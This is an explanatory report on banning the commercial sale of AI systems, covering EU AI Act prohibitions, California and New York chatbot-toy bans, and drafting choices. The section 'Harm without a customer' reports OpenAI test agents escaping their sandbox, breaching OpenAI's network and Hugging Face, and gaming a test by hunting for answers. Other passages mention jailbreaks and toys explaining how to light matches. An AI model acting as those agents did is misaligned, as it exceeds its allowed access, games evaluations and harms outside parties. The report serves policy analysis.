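# Banning the commercial sale of AI systems: effects on research, open release and risk

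## What a ban on selling AI systems covers and what it leaves lawful

A ban on the commercial sale of AI systems is a law that forbids people and companies to supply some class of AI systems to customers. Depending on the wording, a developer may still be free to train the same system, use it internally or give it away, though some sale bans also forbid one or more of these activities. No general ban on selling AI appears to exist anywhere. The laws in force or about to take effect each cover a narrow class, such as toys containing chatbots, so the effects of a general ban have to be inferred from these smaller cases.

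### From training to use

Suppose a teddy bear uses a language model, a program that answers in ordinary language, to talk to a child. Several parties handled the model before it reached the child, and a law can treat each of them differently.

A developer trains a model by running a very large body of text through a program and adjusting the program's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the output becomes useful. The resulting model is essentially a large file. It needs an interface, instructions and usually some filters before most people would call it an AI system. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also distinguishes models from systems. Its definition of "general-purpose AI model", reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

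*Internal deployment* means that a developer uses its own system inside the company without offering it to customers, for example to write code or help build the system's successor. The AI Act can still apply to some of this use, because its term *putting into service* covers supplying a system "for own use" in the Union for its intended purpose, as well as supplying it directly to a deployer for first use. Under the Act, one company can be both the *provider*, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority.

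The developer may also publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is called *open-weight release*. The download is often free, and afterwards the developer has no reliable way to monitor how people use their copies or to recall the copies.

With *hosted access*, the model stays on the supplier's or a cloud company's computers, and customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. Talking toys can work this way. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) quotes the New York governor's office on toys that "use the internet to hold conversations with kids." The supplier of a hosted model can record customers' requests and the model's responses, and can cut off a customer's access at short notice.

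To build an AI teddy bear, a toy maker pays for access to a model or downloads an open one, then adds the fur, the microphone and some instructions on how to talk to children. Under the AI Act, a company that builds a model into its own system is a *downstream provider*, whether the model is its own or another firm's. Mattel, one of the largest toy makers in the world, has announced a partnership with OpenAI to support AI-powered products, according to *Author of Nation's First Chatbot Protections Proposes First-In-The-Nation Moratorium*, a press release from the office of Steve Padilla, the California state senator behind that state's toy law.

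Last comes use. A parent buys the bear and a child talks to it, and only here may some of the trouble show. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several AI toys and found, in Padilla's office's summary, that they could talk about how to start a fire with matches and about sex. (The parent, incidentally, is not a deployer under the AI Act, which leaves out personal, non-professional activity.)

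Real systems skip some of these steps. Many models never go open-weight, and a single company can do everything from training to the finished product. A system can also fall between steps, because under certain conditions the AI Act lets a provider test it with real people outside the laboratory and does not count the test as supply.

Whether a ban covers free products depends on how it defines a *sale*. In everyday speech, a sale involves money. The EU's AI Act uses the broader term *placing on the market*, which means first making a system or model available in the Union as part of a business activity, whether customers pay for it or get it "free of charge." That term covers a company's free chatbot app, but a statute that forbade only exchange for money would not.

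### Four kinds of rule

A *ban on development* forbids anyone to train or build a class of systems, so that no new systems of that class should exist to deploy, publish or sell. By itself, it does not restrict models built before it took effect.

A *sale ban* applies later in the process, to hosted access and finished products, and also to open-weight release if the ban covers free supply. New York's toy law, like California's, forbids manufacture as well as sale. The manufacturing ban covers only the toy and leaves it lawful to train and run the model inside, so the law is not a ban on AI development.

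*Licensing* forbids an activity until an authority approves the developer or the system. For example, a company may spend years developing a drug but may not market it until a regulator approves it. A legislature could require a licence to train very large models, publish weights or sell access. If the authority never grants the licence, the requirement works as a ban.

*Use-based regulation* governs what people do with a system, regardless of who made or supplied it. A rule against scanning crowds with facial recognition applies to a police force whether it bought the software, wrote it or downloaded it for free. The vendor may still sell the software to buyers who have a lawful use for it.

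Actual statutes combine rules on sale with rules on use. Article 1 of the AI Act, available in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, lists common rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, along with prohibitions and special requirements for high-risk systems. The prohibitions are in Article 5. Most of them cover all three acts, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II* shows, so a company may neither sell a banned system nor run it for itself. One prohibition makes the sale rule depend on the use. The Act forbids supplying a system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime purely from a profile of that person, but only when it is supplied "for this specific purpose," so a general statistics package that somebody could use that way can still be sold.

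### The sale bans that exist

The EU's list of prohibited practices is the widest. *Prohibited practices*, a short guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the list's targets as manipulation, exploitation, and social control or surveillance. In 2026, EU legislators added "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, 2026) announced that the addition had taken effect.

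New York and California have passed laws to halt sales of AI chatbot toys. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's five-year ban on 24 November 2026 (King, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, 2026). Each violation can cost up to $15,000 a day (Fingerlakes1.com, *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York*, 2026), but the law takes effect only after the holiday shopping season (The Dispute Index, *AI chatbot toy ban*, 2026). California's law (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026) had apparently not taken effect by early December, when Belsky wrote that the state "will pause" sales (*When a toy becomes a friend*, 2026).

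| What the law forbids | Where | Since when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying or using AI for certain kinds of manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and crime prediction, among other practices | European Union | 2 February 2025 | Bundesnetzagentur; artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| Supplying or using AI that makes intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | European Union | 2 December 2026 | Radel-Cormann |
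| Making or selling toys for under-16s that include a companion chatbot | California | Signed 10 September 2026; not yet in force in early December 2026; expires 1 January 2031 | GovBuddy; Belsky |
| Making, distributing or selling toys with built-in AI chatbots | New York | From 22 February 2027, for five years | The Dispute Index |

Some American cities and states have also banned certain software that landlords use to set rents. More toy laws may follow. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* mentions a bill in Congress and a Maryland bill that died. None of the laws in the table forbids the sale of a general-purpose model as such. The EU prohibitions also cover use, while the California text covers only making, selling, and holding or offering stock for sale, so a family that already owns a chatbot toy does not violate it by using the toy.

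### The United Nations call of 2021

UN human rights officials first asked states to stop granting export licences for surveillance equipment until safeguards existed. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, extended the idea to AI in a report to the Human Rights Council, *The right to privacy in the digital age*. She recommended that states impose "moratoriums on the sale and use of AI systems" that put human rights at high risk, and keep the moratoriums in place until adequate safeguards exist. Her stated reason was that it can take time to assess and address the risks.

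The report makes several other recommendations that are easy to confuse with this one. The High Commissioner wanted an outright ban on applications that no safeguard could make lawful under human rights law, such as governments' social scoring of individuals. For remote biometric recognition in public places, such as live facial recognition, the report proposes a moratorium only on use and sets conditions for lifting it, including proof that the systems have no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. It also proposes export controls for surveillance technology. None of these recommendations would require anyone to stop developing AI systems, though companies that design them would have to carry out what the report calls human rights due diligence, meaning regular checks on whom a system might harm.

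Such recommendations do not bind states, and no state appears to have adopted a moratorium of that breadth. The EU prohibitions come closest in subject matter, but they did not originate with the UN. The European Commission published its proposal in April 2021, before the United Nations report, which cites it. The prohibitions became enforceable on 2 August 2025, and by early 2026 no authority had announced any action under them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

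The American toy laws look more like what the High Commissioner had in mind, since they stop sales temporarily. However, they end on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has produced the safeguards. Here too, it is doubtful that the UN inspired the laws. When Padilla's office announced the California bill, it justified it by citing the toy tests and the suicides of two teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and did not mention the UN.

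### What supporters and opponents claim

Supporters say first that a sale ban gives time to address safety. Senator Steve Padilla described California's pause on AI toys as time "to craft the appropriate safety guidelines", a task for legislators. In a later statement, his office said the pause should last until manufacturers have worked out the dangers in their products. In New York, a task force is to study how the toys affect children's development during the moratorium, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*.

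Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argues that a temporary ban "simply postpones" the safety concerns, because lawmakers will face the same regulatory question when it expires. The Toy Association, which represents the industry, also opposes moratoriums and would prefer the study without the ban, according to The Dispute Index.

The other claim in favour is that a company has less reason to rush out a product it cannot sell. In *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), from Senator Andrew Gounardes's office, the New York bill's sponsor blamed "the rush to sell these toys to young children" and accused technology companies of putting profits before safety. Applied to AI in general, which is a long step from toys, the argument would be that developers who cannot sell their systems gain less by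 finishing first and have less revenue to spend on the next ones.

Opponents can reply that AI systems also cause harm without being sold. A company can misuse a model it built for itself or lose control of it, and a stranger can misuse a model that its developer gave away. Governments build systems too. The United Nations report describes a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that let central and local authorities pool data they had previously kept separate. It targeted poor and minority neighbourhoods until a court struck it down as a breach of privacy. The harm came from how public authorities used the system, so a ban on sales would have mattered only if they had needed a vendor.

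The remaining objection is *displacement*, in which an activity or harm moves from something a law bans to something it still allows. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes the toys as running on the same technology as general chatbots such as Grok. A child who cannot have an AI toy may instead use a chatbot on a parent's tablet, which toy inspectors will not check. With a general ban, the worry is that developers would keep their strongest systems for their own use, and outsiders would lose one way of finding out what those systems do. PIRG, for example, could test talking toys because companies were selling them.

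## Finding out whether the harm comes from the sale

AI toys are an easy case for a sale ban. A child learns from a teddy bear how to light a match because a company sold the bear, so if such sales were banned, few children would learn it that way. Many of the other harms people fear from AI can occur without a sale. A model that is good at breaking into computers might do so during a test in its developer's laboratory, for a paying customer, or on the machine of a criminal who downloaded it for free. A ban on sales would directly prevent only the customer's break-in. Assessing any proposed ban therefore starts with sorting the feared harms by whether they arise in development, through a sale or after a free release.

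### Sorting harms by stage

For each harm, the drafter can ask whether it would still happen if nobody had ever sold the system. If so, the harm comes from the laboratory or from free copies. Otherwise, it comes from paid access or from a finished product.

Laboratory harms include accidents during training and testing, and misuse by employees. They also include theft of a model's weights, because the thief needed no sale to get them, even though the damage may happen elsewhere. Harms of paid access come from customers who misuse a hosted model, and harms of free copies come from people who misuse a model they run themselves. Someone who buys a product such as the teddy bear may intend no harm and still be harmed by it.

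A sale ban directly affects paid access and products. It affects free copies only if it also covers free supply, and it affects the laboratory only indirectly.

Harms have to be sorted by how they arise, because a category like "cyberattacks" will appear at every stage. Some harms also cross from one stage to another. For example, a developer may train a fault into a model that hurts nobody until a hospital buys it. Stopping the sale would protect the hospital's patients, so this counts as a harm of sale, but the developer would still have the faulty model and might well keep using it.

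Many AI companies' safety policies concentrate on testing a model before its public release. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this is inadequate. It compared such testing with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because the main risk of those products is to the consumer. A sale ban makes much the same assumption about where the danger lies, and three episodes from 2026 show how far that assumption is correct.

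### Claude Mythos, withheld and then sold

In the spring of 2026 the AI company Anthropic imposed something like a partial sale ban on itself. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, through a programme named Project Glasswing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), Anthropic warned that the model might be used in cyberattacks if software makers could not first test their own defences against it. The policy institute IAPS calls this approach "differential access" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

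The harm Anthropic described came mostly from paid access. Its own staff already had the model, and the danger was in letting outsiders use it.

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking skill. To find out, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of that skill into one index. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Most of those tests measure how well a model writes exploits, code that takes advantage of a known flaw. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and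 older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a code library that experts have checked about as thoroughly as any, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The general public waited nine weeks, until 9 June, when Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Its main safeguard is that it passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By then OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI found very close to an early internal version of Mythos Preview, though clearly weaker than the version the Glasswing partners received.

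The nine weeks gave the partners a head start on repairs. A legal ban could last longer and would also bind rivals, so we can't learn much about its effects from one company's restraint. A ban would still face the problem that free models were catching up, which Uren (2026) raised in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

A strict ban could also have done worse than Anthropic's own restriction, because Project Glasswing was a form of supply. A statute that covered free supply as well as sale, as the AI Act does, might forbid a developer to give such a model to Microsoft for defensive work, and defenders would lose their head start.

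The US government then took the two newer models off the market, more or less by accident. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order ended on 30 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, and Bove (2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

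Unlike an ordinary sale ban, which applies only to customers, this order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted them for Mythos 5.

The two sides also disagreed about what the order prevented. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government to be worried about a "jailbreak", a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. It had reviewed the evidence and thought that other commercial models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same things without any trick. If so, the order prevented very little, because an attacker could buy access to another company's model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this. The argument is also weaker against a general ban, which would stop the other sellers too and leave the attacker with only free models and suppliers abroad.

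### Harm without a customer

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI had not sold and never meant to sell broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, on computers that were supposed to have no internet connection. The agents escaped, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network, and then reached Hugging Face.

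Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, attributes the main intrusion to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

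The agents were in effect cheating on a test by looking for answers to its tasks, some of which may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

OpenAI's comparison with its commercial products is the most useful part for anyone weighing a sale ban, because the customers' version would have been safer here. The test agents lacked the protections OpenAI puts around models for customers. When the company later measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure in such tests, it found that the usual ChatGPT set-up could cut the tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also believes that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

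Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

OpenAI runs such tests partly to decide what safeguards its products need, so a defender of the sale ban could plausibly argue that a company with no products to launch might run fewer of them and have fewer accidents. But a developer that kept using its models in-house would then know less about them, and the model behind the July break-in was not a future product. OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training, which no law about sales would have required, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

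The December episode concerns knowledge gained from unreleased models. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing such models. They had told the US government, were withholding their methods, and saw no immediate threat to the public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, months earlier, the company's researchers had used the restricted Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. That attack affected no system in use.

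Such discoveries can do good or harm even if nobody sells the model. Attackers gain if the methods leak or a less scrupulous laboratory finds them first. The two companies said they ran the tests partly so that developers could warn the right people and give defenders time to replace the weak cryptography. A sale ban alone would not prevent either outcome. The companies also said they were adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models, so they evidently think some of the risk comes from the models they use internally.

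### Internal deployment and the law

Developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next ones. Besides break-ins, researchers who study internal deployment worry that a system pursuing something its developers did not intend could pass the fault on to its successors before anybody notices. They also worry that a company, or a few people within it, could gain a great deal of power from systems that no outsider has seen.

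In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) write that companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their systems in-house, which comply with any request, unlike the versions customers get. Companies may let these systems read confidential code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of the market because decisions made with in-house systems shape what the company can sell later and how soon.

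They find three gaps in the rules of the EU and the United States. It is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use. Many rules call for an assessment at a fixed moment, such as a launch, while a company may change an in-house system every week. Regulators also cannot find out for themselves which systems exist.

Laws and bills differ in how they treat developers' internal use of AI systems. The AI Act seems to cover it, with a narrow exception for systems that serve only scientific research. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires quarterly summaries of internal use, but leaves the key word "extensively" undefined and provides for no independent check. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would be enforceable only once a developer released a system to outsiders. If a complete sale ban were also in force, a developer that obeyed the ban and gave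 nothing away would never become subject to the bill's enforcement, however powerful its systems were.

Some legislators have proposed regulating AI while it is still in the laboratory, the stage at which the July and December events took place. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced development until a new agency had rules in place. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems "at all stages of the lifecycle".

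A sale ban would deprive outsiders of other evidence besides tests like PIRG's. Kwon and Casper list users' reports, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny among the signals that a system on the market produces, and internal deployment produces none of them. The July incident is a partial exception, since Hugging Face noticed the intruder, but a regulator can hardly rely on break-ins by models to learn which models exist.

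### An invented calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose AI causes 100 units of harm a year: 30 in laboratories, 50 through paid access (including products) and 20 through free copies. If a sale ban stops 80% of the paid-access harm, it prevents 40 units of it and leaves 10.

Some people who lose paid access will turn to free models. Suppose a quarter of the 40 units of harm moves with them and becomes 1.5 times as large, because nobody monitors a private copy or can switch it off. The harm from free copies then rises by 15, to 35. If laboratory harm also falls by a fifth, to 24, because developers have less money and less reason to hurry, the total is 24 + 10 + 35 = 69, so the ban has removed almost a third of the harm.

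Now suppose that half of the 40 units move and secrecy raises laboratory harm by half. The total becomes 45 + 10 + 50 = 105, so the ban has made matters slightly worse. The table gives these two cases and some others.

| Share of the stopped harm that moves to free models | Laboratory harm falls by a fifth | Laboratory harm unchanged | Laboratory harm rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 69 | 75 | 90 |
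| Half | 84 | 90 | 105 |
| Three quarters | 99 | 105 | 120 |

If half the harm moves, or laboratory harm rises by half, the ban still helps as long as the other quantity stays at its more favourable value. If both happen, the total rises above 100. If *m* is the share that moves and *g* is the proportional change in laboratory harm, the total is 60 + 60*m* + 30*g*, and the ban reduces harm whenever 60*m* + 30*g* is less than 40.

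If nothing changes in the laboratory, whether the ban increases or reduces harm depends only on the share of harm that moves to free models multiplied by how much worse it becomes there. The ban increases harm when this product is greater than one. If the harm becomes 1.5 times as bad, for example, more than two thirds of it must move. If free models were no more dangerous than paid ones, displacement alone could never make the ban harmful.

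The laboratory's share of the harm at the start matters just as much. If the 100 units had been 60 in the laboratory, 20 through paid access and 20 through free copies, a rise of one half in laboratory harm would add 30 units, while even a perfect ban on sales could remove only 20. Once laboratory harm is rising, how well the ban works matters too. In the original example, where a quarter of the stopped harm moves and laboratory harm rises by half, the total is 90. If the ban stopped only 40% of the paid-access harm, the total would be 102.5.

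Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for AI. We know from the events of 2026 that the laboratory's share is above zero, but we know little about its size. A ban could raise or lower laboratory harm, since lost revenue and secrecy would have opposite effects. The calculation also puts everyday harms and rare disasters into the same unit, so a small chance of a catastrophe in a laboratory could outweigh everything else. It leaves out the good that sold systems do, including helping Glasswing partners repair flaws. A drafter who cannot put even rough ranges on the share that moves and on the change in laboratory harm does not yet know whether the ban would help.

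### Gradual sale as a way of finding faults

Many AI developers argue that selling models in gradual steps makes them safer. Each new model is only somewhat stronger than the last, they say, so its faults come to light while they can do only limited damage, and the developer can correct them before the next step. On this view, the same faults would build up unseen under a sale ban, and the public might first encounter them in a far more powerful system when the ban ended or a model escaped.

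Anthropic's release of Fable 5 gives some support for this. The company kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. It expected somebody to eventually find a method that worked broadly, and it relied on monitoring to catch the attack. It also deliberately made the safeguards too strict at launch, planning to relax them as testing continued. None of this would work without customers. OpenAI's experience also supports this view, since the company had better protections around its commercial models than around its experiments. It is impossible to know whether it would have developed those protections without customers to protect, but it seems less likely.

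The reply is that customers then bear the risk of the test, and so do people who are not customers. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Few of them would have thought they were taking part in an experiment. The victim of a hacker who uses the model has not agreed to take part, and neither has a six-year-old with a talking toy bear. Researchers usually need a patient's consent before they try an unapproved drug, and it is hard to see why software should be exempt when the possible injuries are serious.

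The argument also depends on the steps being small. A model seven months ahead of the trend is a fairly large step, and Anthropic responded in April by putting off general sale. Gradual sale works best when the developer can also withdraw a model. This is possible with hosted access, and Anthropic did it in June when it switched off two models for everyone, but nobody can withdraw weights that are already on thousands of private computers.

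Limited release avoids part of the problem. The companies in Project Glasswing knew what they were getting and had security staff to deal with it. However, a few dozen expert firms will find different faults from those found by millions of ordinary users. For example, a bank's security team would probably never have asked an AI teddy bear about matches. OpenAI tried to get some of the benefits of both limited and wide release with its Astra model in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it planned to release the model widely but initially keep the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. A ban on all supply would rule out the testers' version as well as the public one.

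## Wording the prohibition

After tracing a harm to the sale of an AI system, a drafter has to decide which systems the prohibition covers, which acts it forbids and by whom, and what the person must have known or intended. The drafter then has to set the exclusions, the penalty and the dates. Two 2026 laws, California's SB 867 on chatbot toys and the EU's ban on nudification systems, made these choices very differently.

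The California law drew on PIRG's tests of four toys on sale in 2025, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes in *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026). Three of the four toys ran on a version of ChatGPT, although OpenAI does not allow users under 13. Kumma, a stuffed bear made by FoloToy, had less consistent safeguards than the others. It reliably told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It explained how to light a match, while warning that matches were for grown-ups. When a researcher mentioned kink, it introduced new sexual ideas.

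Euronews (2026) reports that the EU had mainly treated "nudification" as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, which meant dealing with pictures after someone had made them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead targets the tool by adding two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act.

### Which systems

To be covered in California, a product must meet the definition of a toy and include a *companion chatbot*. The text that GovBuddy reproduces defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The state had written this definition a year earlier for SB 243, a law on chatbot apps.

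The word "capable" matters because a bear sold as a spelling tutor can still be a companion chatbot if it is able to act as a friend. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill would not prohibit educational technologies. However, the law has no exception for educational toys, so a talking tutor is allowed only if its chatbot does not meet the definition.

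The definition also does not fit the toy tests well. A bear can explain how matches work without having a relationship with a child. A manufacturer could wipe the bear's memory after every conversation and argue that it can no longer sustain a relationship, yet the bear could still give the same explanation. The word "including" leaves room to reply that memory is only one way of meeting social needs, and a court could rule either way. The definition suits the other worry behind the bill much better, that children become attached to chatbots and confide in them.

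Hello Barbie, Mattel's 2015 doll, is a harder case. It sent a child's recorded words to a server, which picked the most relevant reply from thousands of scripted lines. It also had a memory and could bring up details from a conversation weeks earlier, but it is arguable whether choosing among scripted lines makes a response "adaptive". A drafter who wants to ban only toys that compose their own sentences should probably write that into the definition.

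The definition of a toy changed during the bill's passage. In the version of 14 May, a toy was a product that its manufacturer designed or intended for play by children under 18. In the signed law, it is a "physical product" that somebody "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for children under 16 to play with. The lower age makes a robot companion for 17-year-olds lawful. The word "marketed" broadens the ban, because a company whose advertisements show six-year-olds cannot avoid it by saying that the product was meant for adults. Senator Steve Padilla's office gave both ages when it announced the bill's final passage, 16 in two places and 18 in a third.

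The Civil Justice Association of California, which opposed the bill, had complained that "toy" could cover many consumer products with AI features that nobody would ordinarily call toys. Adding the word "physical" met part of this complaint, whether or not that was the aim, because apps and websites are now clearly outside the law. The word does not settle whether a talking desk ornament that both adults and twelve-year-olds buy is a toy. The association also warned that a ban without clear, objective standards would invite lawsuits, but the law includes no test that a toy could pass in order to go on sale.

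The EU defines the forbidden system by its output. Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material and pornographic performances, as a 2011 EU directive defines them. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, add that wholly synthetic abuse material is also a grave threat. They treat material as realistic if the face, voice or body is credible, even if the setting is absurd. A believable nude of a real politician would therefore count even if it showed the politician riding a dragon, but a cartoon would not.

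A definition based on output, taken literally, covers many image generators, because a determined user can often get one to produce a nude. The EU legislators addressed this by adding conditions about the provider's purpose and safeguards, discussed below.

The definition of AI itself is more worrying for a general sale ban. California's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. On its own, this seems to include spam filters and route planners. That breadth does no harm in SB 867, because the words "toy" and "companion chatbot" narrow what it covers. A general ban would need narrowing words of its own, or it would cover much of the software industry.

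### Which acts

SB 867 forbids anyone to manufacture, sell or exchange such a toy, to possess one with intent to sell or exchange it, or to display or offer one to a retailer for sale or exchange. California's older ban on toys contaminated with toxic substances uses the same verbs. They cover the supply chain as well as retail sales. A company that keeps the toys in a warehouse intending to sell them breaks the law before anyone has bought one, and so does a wholesaler who offers them to a shop.

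No verb in California's law covers giving a toy away. New York's law also forbids distribution, which should include gifts. A company that made its toys abroad and gave them away in California to promote something else could at least argue that it had neither sold nor exchanged them. If it made them in California, the ban on manufacture would apply, apparently even if it shipped every toy to another state.

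The EU's prohibitions cover placing on the market, putting into service, and use. The main guide to these terms is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #24* (2025), the Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include supply through an API, through the cloud, by direct download, as a physical copy or inside a physical product. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* likewise reports that the means of supply is irrelevant.

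A company that provides hosted access keeps the model, so it can argue that it sold a service and not a system. If a ban used only the word "sell", every large AI company could make this argument. Naming hosted access in the text of the ban is safer than leaving it to guidelines.

The EU term is narrower than "sell" in one respect, because it covers only the *first* making available of a system in the Union. A shop that resells a system somebody else has already supplied there may not be placing it on the market. California's verb applies to every sale, including resales.

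*Putting into service* already covers a provider's own use, and Freshfields reports that the European Commission includes "in-house development and deployment" in the term. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a company or public authority that becomes a provider by building a chatbot for itself and starting to use it in the Union under its own name.

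Some doubt this reading. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act's definition mentions supply and own use but not development, and that the Act elsewhere excludes research and testing before a launch. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats the coverage of internal deployment as an open question. The Act does not define "supply" and, unlike California's SB 53, never mentions internal deployment by name. Pistillo himself reads the Act as covering in-house systems other than purely scientific ones. The guidelines are not binding, so the question stays open until the Court of Justice of the European Union rules on it. A drafter can avoid years of such argument by stating whether the ban covers a developer's use of its own system.

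The Act does not define "use" either. According to Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission interprets the term to include any deployment or integration of a system after its supply, as well as any misuse, foreseeable or not. The legislators later chose a narrower rule for nudification.

### Which persons

SB 867 begins "No person shall", so it covers manufacturers, importers and toy shops. On a plain reading, it also covers a parent who sells an old talking bear at a garage sale. The parent is unlikely to end up in court, but a drafter could exclude such private sales by limiting the ban to people acting in the course of business, as the EU does in its rules on market placement.

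Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited acts without specifying who must commit them. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* concludes that the prohibitions therefore apply to anyone who places a banned system on the market, not only to providers. The new nudification rule, however, prohibits use only by *deployers*, a category that excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. A teenager who uses a nudification app on a classmate's photograph at home therefore does not break the AI Act. The company that supplied the app may well have broken it, and the recitals leave room for criminal law to deal with the teenager.

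Applying a sale ban to an app's makers rather than its users is defensible, because a regulator can find the makers more easily and a maker can disable a banned feature for everyone at once. However, such a ban protects nobody against a user who already has a working copy.

Both laws apply to some companies outside their territory. The EU's covers any provider that places a system on the Union market, wherever its offices are. When a Chinese toy maker sells into California, the retailer is usually easier to sue than the manufacturer, which explains much of the argument about what retailers should have to know.

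### What the person must know or intend

A shop that sells a doll containing a companion chatbot breaks SB 867 even if it believes the doll only plays recordings. The California Retailers Association asked the legislature to make retailers liable only if they *knowingly* sold a banned toy, but the signed law does not include that word.

The retailers' concern was reasonable, because a shop cannot easily inspect the software in every toy, and an update can turn a harmless robot into a companion chatbot while it sits on the shelf. But a "knowingly" standard would reward shops for not asking what the software does, and an injured family would have to prove what the purchasing staff at a large chain had known. Without that standard, a retailer has a strong reason to demand a written assurance from its suppliers.

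A compromise could follow the retailers' own example, California's Song-Beverly Consumer Warranty Act. Under that act, a seller can break the law without knowing it, but one who knowingly fails to comply faces enhanced penalties. A ban on selling AI systems could likewise let a court order any seller to stop, while only those who knew would owe more than the buyer's actual loss.

The EU rule is more elaborate. Article 5(1a), which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, limits the ban on supply to two situations. In one, the system's *intended purpose* is to make the forbidden material. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, advertisements and sales materials, so the ban would very likely cover an app advertised as able to undress anyone from a single photograph.

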